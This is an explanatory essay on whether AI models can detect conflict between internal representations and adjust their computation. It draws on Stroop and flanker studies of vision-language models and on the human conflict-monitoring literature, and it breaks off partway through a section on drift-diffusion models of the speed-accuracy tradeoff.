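# Can AI models detect conflict among their own internal representations and spend more computation on it?

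## What it would mean for a model to notice conflict and think longer

The Stroop task is a psychological test in which a person sees the name of one colour printed in ink of another and has to name the ink. If the word RED is printed in blue, the right answer is "blue", but a practised reader has read "red" before saying anything. The two answers interfere with each other, so people hesitate and occasionally say the word instead. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) asked a hundred students to name the colours of a hundred solid squares, which took them 63 seconds on average. Naming the same colours when they appeared as mismatched words took 110 seconds. Ink colour interfered much less with reading, as a separate group took only about two seconds longer to read a hundred colour words in mismatched ink than in black. According to one influential theory,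 the brain measures how strongly the competing responses are active and tightens control when that measure is high.

Whether anything comparable happens in AI models is a newer question. Researchers can give the same trial to a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written instruction and responds with text. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used ten colour words, each in ten inks, and one of their prompts was "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" The model replies with a single word, "blue" or "red". Nobody can tell from that word alone whether the other answer was ever a candidate inside the model, or whether the model used more computation on this picture than it would have on RED printed in red.

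Representational conflict means that two or more incompatible answers, actions or beliefs are active inside a system at the same time. It can't be inferred from whether the reply is right or wrong. Suppose a model is asked to name the colour in which the word "red" is printed, and the colour is blue. It can answer "red" without any conflict if it registers the word but not its colour, and if it answers "blue", both colours may still have been active until almost the last step.

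### Stroop and flanker trials

Psychologists call a trial incongruent when the distracting feature points to a different answer from the relevant one, as when the word RED appears in blue ink, and congruent when both point to the same answer, as when RED appears in red ink. The congruency effect is the loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent trials. In *The Stroop Effect*, MacLeod also mentions other baselines, such as a row of Xs or the word TABLE in coloured ink. Researchers need a baseline because naming a colour takes time even without conflict, so only the difference between conditions isolates the effect of the conflict.

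In the flanker task, the distraction sits beside the target. A person sees a row of letters and responds only to the middle one, pressing, say, the right-hand key for H or K and the left-hand key for S or C. HHHKHHH is congruent because H and K call for the same key. HHHSHHH is incongruent because the outer letters call for the wrong key, and people respond to it more slowly. Many later versions use arrows, with the central arrow pointing one way and its neighbours the other. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned both tasks into image questions, with arrows, numbers, letters and emoji as flanker symbols.

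Either task works only if the instruction makes one of the two answers wrong. Teker and colleagues also tried "What color is the word in this image?", which can refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. A model that replies "red" may simply have taken the question the other way. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, told the models not to read the words and to report only the ink colour, but concedes that how well a model understands the task could still affect the results.

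### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network, and so is the part of a vision-language model that writes the reply. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a vision-language model, an image encoder adds vectors for the picture. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the end of the question can include information from the picture. The feed-forward block then transforms the information gathered at each position separately.

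Each block adds its result to the vector that is already there. The running total at a position is the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that Ferrando and colleagues take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h is the vector at some position, then after layer n

h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output(n) + feed-forward output(n).

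Because each layer adds its output to the same vector, information about the word from layer 5 and information about the ink from layer 9 can both be present at a later layer, unless a layer in between has cancelled one of them. It therefore makes sense to look for two rival answers in that one vector.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If "blue" scores 3, "red" scores 2 and everything else is negligible, "blue" gets a probability of about 0.73 and "red" about 0.27. If the scores were 3 and −3, the probabilities would be roughly 0.998 and 0.002. The model picks a token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and runs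 again to produce the next one.

### Why a hard trial costs no more than an easy one

Producing the 0.73 took as much computation as producing the 0.998. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, passes every token through all 32 of its layers, whether the two leading candidates are nearly tied or far apart. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues point out in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) that some tokens are much harder to predict than others, yet most large language models spend a fixed amount of computation on each. The amount is only nearly fixed, because attention has more earlier positions to read as a text grows. But that increase depends on the length of the text, and the congruent and incongruent pictures come with the same question.

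An ordinary transformer that answers in one word has no counterpart to the 47 extra seconds that Stroop's students needed. Researchers who test for a congruency effect in such models instead count errors or, like Hu, measure the probability the model gives to the correct colour.

A system can still do more work on one input than on another, most commonly by writing more tokens. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers. The model runs all its layers again for each token, and attention can draw on everything written so far. In a 32-layer model, 300 tokens of reasoning add 9,600 layer applications before the answer.

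A designer can also make a model run the same layers several times before it produces a token. *LT2* (2026) describes such looped transformers. Some use a fixed number of loops for every token, while others vary the number and so need a halting mechanism.

A model can also think longer through sampling, which means making several attempts at the same question and choosing among them. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with extending a single attempt, e.g. by appending the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish. An extended attempt may stay anchored to its early mistakes. Separate attempts avoid that but require a way to select the best one.

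The model may also call a tool or ask a person for help. On the RED trial, a few lines of code that read the colour of the pixels would determine the answer. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tests a similar option to asking a person. Before answering, the model chooses whether to answer directly for full credit, request a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Asking for help may add almost nothing to the model's own computation, but it is included here because a system that detected conflict could also respond by handing over the decision (deferring) or withholding an answer (abstaining).

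Using a bigger model is different from having a model think longer. Wang and colleagues measure computational resources by the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network, and compare small models with large ones. A larger network does more arithmetic on every trial, easy or hard. The comparison can show whether size helps with conflict, but not whether a single model adjusts its effort from one trial to the next.

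### Tools for looking inside

These ideas are testable because researchers can inspect a model's internal vectors. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes those vectors as input. A researcher could record the residual stream on a few hundred congruent and incongruent trials, train a probe to tell them apart, and test it on new ones. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, though the rest of the model may not use it.

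Researchers have to intervene on a signal to find out whether it affects the model's behaviour. One method is steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and watching for a change in behaviour. Teker and colleagues steer CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, by moving its representation of a picture along a direction associated with either the written word or the ink colour, then checking which caption matches best. Another method is ablation, which removes part of the model's internal activity. Hu sets a group of internal features to zero while the model runs and compares its outputs before and after. As in experiments with people, a control condition is important, because an ablation that impairs congruent and incongruent trials equally may only have damaged colour naming or the model's ability to write a sensible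 word.

### Four questions in place of one

Whether a model can notice conflict and think longer is really four questions, and researchers can test them separately:

1. Is the conflict represented inside the model?
2. Can the model itself read it?
3. Does reading it change how much the model computes?
4. Does the extra computation help?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Suppose a probe finds both "red" and "blue" active in the middle layers when the model is shown the word RED printed in blue. If no later layer detects that they compete, only the researcher with the probe has found the conflict. Or the model might detect it and report 60 per cent confidence on this picture against 95 on the congruent one, but write forty tokens of reasoning for each. It would then have detected the conflict without spending more computation on it. Cao and colleagues note that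 detecting its own uncertainty does not by itself make a model retry, check or allocate more computation. Finally, the model might write four hundred tokens on the incongruent picture because it detected the conflict, go back and forth between the two answers, and still wrongly end with "red".

The second question needs a fairly strict sense of "read", in which the model's report depends on its own internal state. The mismatch is in the picture as well as in the model, so a model trained on text about the Stroop effect could call the trial confusing without using any information about its own state. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by changing an internal state, keeping the input text the same, and checking whether the model's report changes too. If the report changes to match the altered state, the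 wording of the input cannot explain the change.

A long chain of thought on a hard trial is weak evidence that the model noticed any conflict, even when the answer is right. Extra computation could improve answers on every trial, including congruent ones, without conflict playing any role. A model could also write more about incongruent pictures because mismatched words are unusual and there is more to describe.

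### Monitoring and control

An older distinction from psychology fits the middle two questions. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognitive processes into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, and control lets the meta-level start, continue or end an object-level activity. Control gives the meta-level no information about the object level, so a system that controls itself needs monitoring as a separate component.

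Their example is a student preparing for an exam. She judges how well she knows an item, which is monitoring. She then compares that judgment with the mastery she thinks the exam demands and either keeps studying or moves on, which is control. The condition for moving on is a stopping rule. In a language model, detecting the conflict would be monitoring, and writing a longer chain of thought because of it would be control.

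Noticing conflict and thinking longer can each occur alone. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. The model with 60 per cent confidence and forty tokens is an example. Cacioli describes the reverse case for language models, a blanket policy that takes no account of which answers are right. A model that wrote a thousand tokens for every picture would fit that description. Nelson and Narens also warn against taking introspective reports at face value. They think researchers should treat such a report like the image in a telescope under test, and examine it for distortions as well as for what it gets right. A model's statement that it was torn between two answers calls for at least the same caution.

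In a transformer it is not obvious where the meta-level would be. Later layers might monitor what earlier ones have written into the residual stream, or the monitoring might happen in words, in the chain of thought. Part of the loop can also lie outside the network. Cao and colleagues ask a model how likely it is to succeed before it tries a problem, and how likely its answer is to be right afterwards. A small classifier, fitted beforehand on a hundred other problems, uses the two scores to determine whether to accept the answer or have the model try again, so the model does the monitoring and a separate program does the controlling. If an arrangement like this improves the answers, the model's reports carry usable information. That would not show whether the same model, left to itself, would have spent more effort on RED in blue than on RED in red. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their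 survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no settled definition of metacognition for language models, and the word often covers plain revision of a draft.

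## How people detect conflict: the monitoring theory and its critics

When a colour word is printed in ink of a different colour, a person naming the ink has to give the colour more weight than the word, although reading is the stronger habit. Psychologists call the processes that make this possible cognitive control. By the late 1990s they had good models of what control does once it is active, but hardly any account of what activates it at the right time. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that without such an account, control remains a homunculus, a little person inside the head who "just knows" when to step in.

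People cannot set the right level of control entirely in advance, because they often learn how hard a task is only by attempting it. In the Stroop task, interference is greater on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones, and smaller when incongruent trials are common than when they are rare. After a mistake, people also tend to be slower and more accurate on the next trial. Some process must therefore track how the task is going. In Nelson and Narens's terms, psychologists had theories of control but still needed a theory of monitoring.

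Many processes run in parallel in the brain, and those that share pathways can interfere with one another. Botvinick and colleagues reasoned that if control exists largely to prevent such interference, then interference is a sign of too little control. They proposed that people have a process that measures conflict and passes the measurement to whatever adjusts attention, and that this process takes place in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

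Pomerleau (1992) had already built something similar, as Botvinick and colleagues describe. His neural network steered a vehicle using images from a camera on top of it. On a road without junctions, the network's output formed a single smooth hump of activation over the range of steering directions. At a fork, both roads activated outputs, and the pattern no longer looked like one hump. Pomerleau measured how far the output differed from a single hump and used this to signal that the vehicle needed guidance from outside the network.

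### Putting a number on conflict

Botvinick and colleagues study conflict in small neural networks. Each unit in these networks has an activation level and affects other units through weighted connections, exciting them if the weight is positive and inhibiting them if it is negative. Two units conflict when both are active and the weight between them is negative, as it is between the units for the responses "red" and "green".

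That settles what conflict is, but not how much of it there is. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who had linked conflict to attention around 1960, listed three requirements for a measure. It should rise as the competing representations become more active, it should rise as more of them compete, and it should be greatest when they are equally active. Several formulas meet these requirements. Botvinick and colleagues chose Hopfield energy, a quantity from the theory of neural networks:

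E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The double sum counts every pair twice. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, count each pair once, since the second count only repeats the first when two units inhibit each other equally. They also set the weight to −1. For two units, the energy is then the product of their activations.

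| Activations of the two units | Energy | Entropy × average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

One strongly active unit produces no conflict if its rival is silent. When total activation is fixed, an even split gives more energy than an uneven one. Two units at 0.5 give 0.25, while units at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. An uneven pair can give more energy if its total is higher; units at 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45. Raising both units to 0.9 gives 0.81. Adding a third unit at 0.5 that inhibits two others at 0.5 would turn one pair into three and raise the energy from 0.25 to 0.75.

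The last column shows the measure Berlyne preferred, which is entropy multiplied by average activation. Entropy describes how spread out a probability distribution is, and for two equally likely options it is 1 bit. Berlyne included the average activation because entropy alone cannot distinguish two weakly active responses from two strongly active ones, since both pairs become 50 per cent each when turned into probabilities. Botvinick and colleagues preferred energy because it uses the activations directly, whereas turning them into probabilities requires further assumptions.

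The absolute size of the energy means little, because it depends on the weight between the response units. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a later code implementation of the Stroop simulation, uses a weight of −2, which would double every energy in the table.

### Conflict on one trial, control on the next

Botvinick and colleagues modelled the Stroop task with a network by Cohen and Huston. The ink colour and the word both activate a shared set of response units, and a task unit, which represents colour naming, strengthens the colour pathway. Botvinick and colleagues added a unit whose activity equals the energy among the response units. This added unit was most active on incongruent trials. Weakening the task unit raised the energy on those trials further, so in this network high conflict indicates weak control.

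A conflict monitor isn't needed to explain why people are slower on incongruent trials. The responses in the network inhibit each other until one wins, and this takes longer when the ink color and the word support different responses. A network without a monitor shows the same slowdown. A congruency effect is therefore evidence that conflict occurred, but not that anything measured it.

The monitor matters once its output changes control. Botvinick and colleagues use the rule

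C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

where C(t) is the strength of control on trial t and E(t) is the energy added up over the whole of that trial. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old level of control carries over, while α and β convert energy into units of control. In their simulation of the flanker task, λ is 0.5, α is 4.41 and β is 1.08. The network has three attention units, for the left, centre and right of the display. The centre unit receives an input of C, held between 0 and 3, and the outer two share what remains of a total of 3.

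Suppose C is 1.5 when the display HHSHH appears, which leaves 0.75 for each side, and suppose the trial produces an energy of 0.40. (Both energies in this example are invented.) Then

C(2) = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.40 + 1.08) = 0.75 + 1.42 = 2.17

The next trial starts with an input of 2.17 to the centre and only 0.41 to each side, so the flankers have less influence. If that trial is SSSSS and produces an energy of 0.05, then

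C(3) = 0.5 × 2.17 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.05 + 1.08) = 1.09 + 0.65 = 1.74

and attention spreads out again. After a long run of trials without any conflict, C would settle at 1.08, with 0.96 on each side, which is hardly any focus at all.

People behave much like this. Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992) found that flankers interfere less after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. After an incongruent trial, people are faster on another incongruent display but slower on a congruent one. One would expect this if they had narrowed their attention and lost the help of flankers that agree with the target. The simulation reproduces both effects, for errors as well as for speed.

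In these simulations, conflict changes control only on later trials, because the energy of trial t enters the rule when that trial is over. A person who follows the rule responds to conflict over the word RED printed in blue by attending more closely to the ink of the next word, not by thinking harder about the current one. Botvinick and colleagues considered whether control might also tighten late in the same trial, but knew of no data showing that it did. The theory is therefore a less direct precedent than it may appear for a model that notices conflict in a question and spends longer on that same question.

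The signal is also crude, because it indicates how much conflict there was but not which representations were competing or what would help. The modellers decided beforehand that extra control would go to the centre of the display in the flanker task and to the ink colour in the Stroop task. In a third simulation, of simple two-way choices, extra control makes later responses slower and more accurate, which is how the theory explains slowing after errors. Botvinick and colleagues discuss richer signals that would also indicate where a conflict occurred, but they had no data on whether the brain uses them.

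One rule covers several phenomena, but with different settings. For the Stroop task, where interference shrinks as incongruent trials become more common, λ is 0.95, so control reflects a long stretch of earlier trials. For two-way choices, α is negative. Botvinick and colleagues report that the overall patterns did not depend on exact values. Still, the simulations show only that such a loop could produce the behaviour, and other mechanisms might produce it too.

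### Whether people adapt to conflict or to something else

In 2003, Mayr, Awh and Laurey raised the simplest rival explanation, that people may simply be faster with a display they have just seen. In a flanker task with the four displays HHHHH, SSSSS, HHSHH and SSHSS, a display can repeat only when consecutive trials are both congruent or both incongruent. Faster responses to repeated displays would therefore make people faster on congruent trials after congruent ones and on incongruent trials after incongruent ones, which is what Gratton and colleagues observed.

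Learning can also produce what looks like an effect of control. When a distracting word appears more often with one target than with the others, people can learn to predict the response from the word. Schmidt and De Houwer (2011) reported that the sequence effect disappeared when they removed both repetitions and learnable pairings.

The congruency sequence effect has also appeared in other experiments that took similar precautions. In *Congruency sequence effects are driven by previous-trial congruency, not previous-trial response conflict*, Weissman and Carp (2013) showed people photographs of faces with the word "male" or "female" printed across them and asked for the gender of the face. Neither a face nor the exact printed word ever appeared twice in a row. In their second experiment, with 26 participants, each combination of face gender and word followed every other combination equally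 often, and each face appeared equally often with each word. People were 28.8 milliseconds slower on incongruent than on congruent trials if the previous trial had been congruent, but only 7.6 milliseconds slower if it had been incongruent. The word could still repeat in a different case, with "male" following "MALE", and Weissman and Carp concede that this might affect the size of the effect. Repetition and learned pairings evidently inflate the effect in some experiments, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

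Weissman and Carp raised a different objection. An incongruent trial usually involves more conflict than a congruent one, but not always. Someone may be so focused that an incongruent word hardly interferes, or so distracted that even a congruent trial is difficult. According to the theory, control should depend on how much conflict actually occurred. To test this, they needed a measure of conflict on single trials, and they used reaction time, an idea they took from defenders of the theory. Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick (2011), in *Errors of interpretation and modeling*, had argued that slow congruent trials are slow because conflict on them is high, and that fast incongruent trials are fast because it is low.

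If so, pairing congruent and incongruent trials with almost identical reaction times should remove the sequence effect. Weissman and Carp matched them to within 5 milliseconds, and the effect remained. In their second experiment, the penalty for an incongruent trial was 33 milliseconds after a matched congruent trial and 9.3 milliseconds after a matched incongruent one. They also compared interference after the slowest and fastest thirds of trials of each type. It should have been smaller after slow trials, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment.

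The second comparison is less decisive than the first. In the later experiment, interference was lower after slow trials, as predicted, by 6.6 milliseconds when the previous trial was incongruent and by 7 when it was congruent. An effect that small is easy to miss with 26 people. In the earlier experiment, which had 23 people, interference was 12 milliseconds higher after slow congruent trials, the opposite of the prediction.

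Something other than conflict may drive the sequence effect. People may expect the next trial to resemble the last. They may concentrate because they find incongruent displays unpleasant, or they may need extra time to switch between handling one kind of trial and the other. All of these explanations require a person to register that a trial was incongruent, but none requires measuring how strongly two responses competed.

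Defenders of the theory can reply that reaction time is a poor measure of conflict because it also varies with alertness and motivation. Some evidence supports this reply. Weissman and Carp cite a study by Burle and colleagues (2002), who recorded muscle activity to detect when a person began to make the wrong response before giving the right one. The congruency effect was absent after trials with such a false start and present after trials without one, regardless of reaction time. The theory predicts this result if false starts measure conflict. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer use reaction time to measure conflict elsewhere, and the theory's defenders have relied on it heavily to interpret brain scans.

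Blais and colleagues objected that people adjust control more finely than the original model allows. Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels (2003) had mixed mostly congruent and mostly incongruent colour words in one list, with half of all trials congruent overall. The Stroop effect was larger for the mostly congruent items. The original model cannot explain this, because it has one setting of control for all colours, and participants can't adjust that setting in advance when they don't know which item is coming next.

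Blais and colleagues confirmed the failure by simulation. They ran two versions of a Stroop network on 1,000 random lists of 192 trials, with "red" and "blue" as mostly incongruent words and "yellow" and "green" as mostly congruent ones. The version with a single control setting showed practically no difference in the Stroop effect, which was 164.2 processing cycles for mostly congruent items and 163.5 for mostly incongruent ones. In the other version, conflict changed attention only to the ink colour that had just appeared, and the effect was 191.5 cycles for mostly congruent items and 161.3 for mostly incongruent ones. This version also handled lists with varying overall shares of congruent trials about as well as the original, with an interaction of 43.1 cycles compared with 42.0.

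The revised network keeps the monitor and measures conflict in the same way, but it stores each adjustment with a particular colour. The adjustment takes effect when that colour returns, which looks more like learning than like a general tightening of attention. Priming could also produce such results, because a mostly congruent word appears more often in its own colour, and people may respond faster to frequent combinations. Blais and colleagues reply that priming should change the influence of both word and colour, whereas a statistical method for separating the two shows a change only in the influence of the word. They acknowledge that this finding also fits poorly with their own network, which adjusts the colour pathway.

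Neither version explains every sequence effect. Removing exact repetitions leaves the simulated effect unchanged when the model has a single setting, but eliminates it when each colour has its own setting. In people, according to Blais and colleagues, removing them shrinks the effect but does not eliminate it. They suggest combining both kinds of control, and in preliminary simulations a combined network produced this intermediate result.

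### The anterior cingulate cortex

Early brain scans showed that the anterior cingulate is more active on incongruent Stroop trials than on congruent ones. This is consistent with a region that monitors conflict, but also with one that exerts control, since incongruent trials require more control. To separate the two, researchers looked for trials with high conflict and weak control.

Carter and colleagues (2000) scanned people doing the Stroop task, with incongruent trials frequent in some blocks and rare in others. People were faster on incongruent trials when these were frequent, which suggests that their control was stronger then. The anterior cingulate was more active on incongruent trials when they were rare. Botvinick, Nystrom and colleagues (1999) used the sequence effect to make a similar comparison in the flanker task. The region responded more strongly to an incongruent display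 when the previous one had been congruent and attention was therefore lax. Botvinick and colleagues argue that a region that exerts control should have shown the reverse in both cases.

Neither study showed that the signal leads to any adjustment. Kerns, Cohen and colleagues (2004) came closer in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, which used the Stroop task and controlled for repetitions. Greater activity in the anterior cingulate on a conflict trial predicted more activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is thought to exert control, and better adjustment of behaviour on the next trial. This sequence matches the theory, but a correlation between successive trials can't establish that the first event caused the second.

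Errors provide another line of evidence. When people make a mistake in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, the error-related negativity, which peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds after the muscles begin to respond. In the simulations by Botvinick and colleagues, conflict follows the mistake because random noise pushes the wrong response over the threshold while the network is still processing the display. The correct response then becomes active too, and the two briefly overlap. In an experiment where people had to wait two seconds before responding, long enough for any competition to end, errors did not produce this voltage.

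Carter and colleagues (1998) tested whether errors and conflict activate the same brain region. People watched a series of letters and pressed one key for an X that followed an A and another key for everything else. Since 70 per cent of trials were an A followed by an X, people expected an X after an A, and any other letter caused conflict. Errors and correct trials with conflict activated the same part of the anterior cingulate. Yet the error-related voltage also appears when people are only told that they have made a mistake, when no responses need be competing. Pain activates the region too. Botvinick and colleagues therefore treat conflict monitoring as one of several functions the region may have. In a later theory, the expected value of control, the region has the broader role of estimating whether control is worth the effort.

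The most serious challenge to the brain evidence is that the activity may reflect time spent on a trial rather than conflict. People take longer on incongruent trials, and a region that is active for as long as someone is working on a trial will appear more active on longer ones. Grinband and colleagues (2011) compared slow congruent trials with fast incongruent ones and found that the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, was more active on the slow congruent ones. Yeung and colleagues replied that this argument assumes conflict must always be greater on incongruent trials, which is not part of the theory.

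That reply does not work for a task with only one possible response. Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Is More Consistent...*, scanned 24 adults doing two tasks. In the first, participants saw three digits and reported which was the odd one out. On a congruent trial such as 100, the other digits were zeros and the target was in its natural position. On an incongruent trial such as 211, the other digits corresponded to a wrong button and the target was in the wrong position. In the second task, participants pressed the same button whenever a pentagon appeared.

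Reaction times averaged 858 milliseconds on incongruent trials, 661 on congruent trials and 376 for the pentagon. Medial frontal activity increased with reaction time in both tasks. Weissman and Carp used the relationship from the pentagon task to estimate how active the region would have been on congruent trials if they had taken as long as incongruent ones. After this correction, the difference between incongruent and congruent trials disappeared, with the t-value falling from 7.68 (far above chance) to −0.71. A critic could argue that even the pentagon task involves some conflict, perhaps between responding and not responding. Weissman and Carp reply that "conflict" would then mean anything that makes people slow, and no experiment could count against the theory.

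The correction goes beyond the data by applying a relationship measured at around 376 milliseconds to the interval between 661 and 858, on the assumption that activity rises in a straight line. Still, this result and the face experiment together pose a problem for the theory. The reply to Grinband and colleagues depends mainly on reaction time tracking conflict, but if it does, slow trials should have been followed by clearly less interference.

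Eye movements provide evidence against the time-on-task account. Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues (2015), in *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict are not Sensitive to Time on Task*, asked 23 women to look at a light on the left or right, shortly after a cue that usually appeared on the same side. On incongruent trials, the cue appeared on the opposite side, and they had to abandon an eye movement they had already begun to plan. Reaction times averaged 185 milliseconds on these trials and 164 on congruent ones. The medial frontal cortex was more active on incongruent trials even when reaction times were matched. It was also more active on fast incongruent trials, averaging 147 milliseconds, than on slow congruent ones, averaging 196, whereas the time-on-task account predicts more activity on the slower trials.

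This result is weaker than the study's title suggests. In a second analysis, similar to the correction used by Weissman and Carp, the remaining difference was not significant after allowing for the number of brain locations tested (p = 0.12). Activity peaked next to the anterior cingulate, in the pre-supplementary motor area, which other researchers associate with switching from one planned action to another. Incongruent cues were also rare, at 15 per cent of trials against 58 per cent for congruent ones, so surprise may have contributed to the result. The study does show that time on task can't explain every congruency effect in the medial frontal cortex.

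Brain scans are poorly suited to settling the matter because stronger neural activity and longer neural activity can produce identical signals, as Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024) explain in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses*. Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem, and neurosurgeons sometimes make them in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. Fu, Beam and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Domain-General Performance Monitoring in the Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded neurons during two tasks with three kinds of conflict. Some neurons responded to conflict in only one task and others in both, and neurons that responded to errors were mixed in among them. Some responded to conflict after it had occurred, in a way that fitted a running estimate of how likely conflict was. This would be consistent with a rule in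 which control depends on several earlier trials.

A neuron that responds to conflict may still play no part in the adjustment. Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012), in *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioural Adaptation*, tested this in patients about to have part of the anterior cingulate surgically destroyed as a treatment. Before the operation, neurons there responded more on trials with more interference, and the patients were faster when a trial was about as difficult as the one before. After the operation, this sequence effect was gone. This result is the strongest evidence that the region contributes to the adjustment, but it comes from a few patients with severe illness who had just undergone brain surgery. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, compared five patients with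 damage to the region with 19 healthy people and concluded that the region is necessary for predicting errors.

### Conflict in reasoning

Stroop and flanker trials last about a second. Wim De Neys and others have looked for conflict detection in problems that give people time to think. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked how much the ball costs. The right answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

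Psychologists had mostly assumed that people who answer 10 cents notice nothing wrong. In *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) compared the problem with a version without the trap, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, the magazine costs $2, and people have to find the price of the banana. People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer about the banana. In *The Doubting System 1*, Johnson, Tubau and De Neys (2016) found that people who got the problem wrong also took longer to answer it than the version without the trap. They were still slower and less confident when they had to keep something else in memory at the same time, which suggests that the doubt does not depend on careful checking.

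De Neys, Vartanian and Goel (2008) had already linked conflict detection to the anterior cingulate in *Smarter Than We Think*. They gave people problems in which a description of a person fitted one group while the statistics favoured another. The anterior cingulate was active even when people ignored the statistics and followed the stereotype. A region of the right prefrontal cortex, associated with suppressing responses, was more active only when they resisted the stereotype. On this reading, monitoring worked but control did not in the people who answered wrongly, because they detected the conflict without acting on it.

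Critics question how general this detection is. In *Are We Good at Detecting Conflict During Reasoning?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2012) noted that the statistics in such problems were extreme, e.g. 995 people from one group and 5 from the other. When they used more moderate figures, people who followed the stereotype no longer slowed down. In *Seeing the Conflict*, Mata, Ferreira and colleagues (2017) tracked eye movements and found that people who answered wrongly paid less attention to the conflicting part of a problem and were worse at telling problems with a conflict from those without. In *Individual Differences in Conflict Detection During Reasoning* (2018), De Neys himself, with Frey and Johnson, found that most people showed lower confidence and longer response times on conflict problems, but that some consistently showed neither.

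Even where the doubt is real, it may not come from a competing answer. People may be more confident about the banana problem simply because the arithmetic is easier. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016), in *The Time Course of Conflict on the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked people's mouse movements as they chose among answers to problems of this type. People who ended up with the right answer first moved towards the intuitive one, but those who chose the intuitive answer showed no pull towards the right one. They may have felt unsure of 10 cents without 5 cents ever having been active, in which case their low confidence would reflect uncertainty rather than representational conflict.

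More thinking doesn't reliably help either. *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and Frederick tried many ways of getting people to reconsider, but participants often kept the wrong answer. Many stood by 10 cents even when shown the simple arithmetic that contradicts it.

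## When to stop thinking: the speed-accuracy tradeoff

Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem may reconsider for a minute and still say 10 cents, while on another problem one extra second can turn a guess into a nearly certain answer. Statisticians and psychologists explain both cases with a mathematical model in which a person collects noisy evidence until one answer is far enough ahead of the other. Requiring a larger lead takes longer but reduces mistakes, provided that the evidence points the right way.

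### Collecting evidence until one answer is ahead

The idea goes back to the Second World War, when the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently worked out a rule for when to stop collecting data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and a person tosses it to find out which. A head is 1.5 times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and the reverse holds for a tail. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, she starts at 1, multiplies by 1.5 for each head, divides by 1.5 for each tail, and stops when the result reaches an upper or a lower limit.

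If she stops as soon as one side is six tosses ahead, the odds are 1.5⁶ to 1, or about 11 to 1. She will be wrong 8 per cent of the time and need 25 tosses on average. If she waits for a lead of twelve, she will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time but need 59 tosses on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

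The logarithm of these odds moves up one step with each head and down one step with each tail. As the steps become smaller and more frequent, this walk turns into a continuous process, the drift-diffusion model, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analyse in detail. Let x be the evidence for the right answer minus the evidence for the wrong one. It starts at 0, and over a short time dt it changes by

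dx = v dt + s dW

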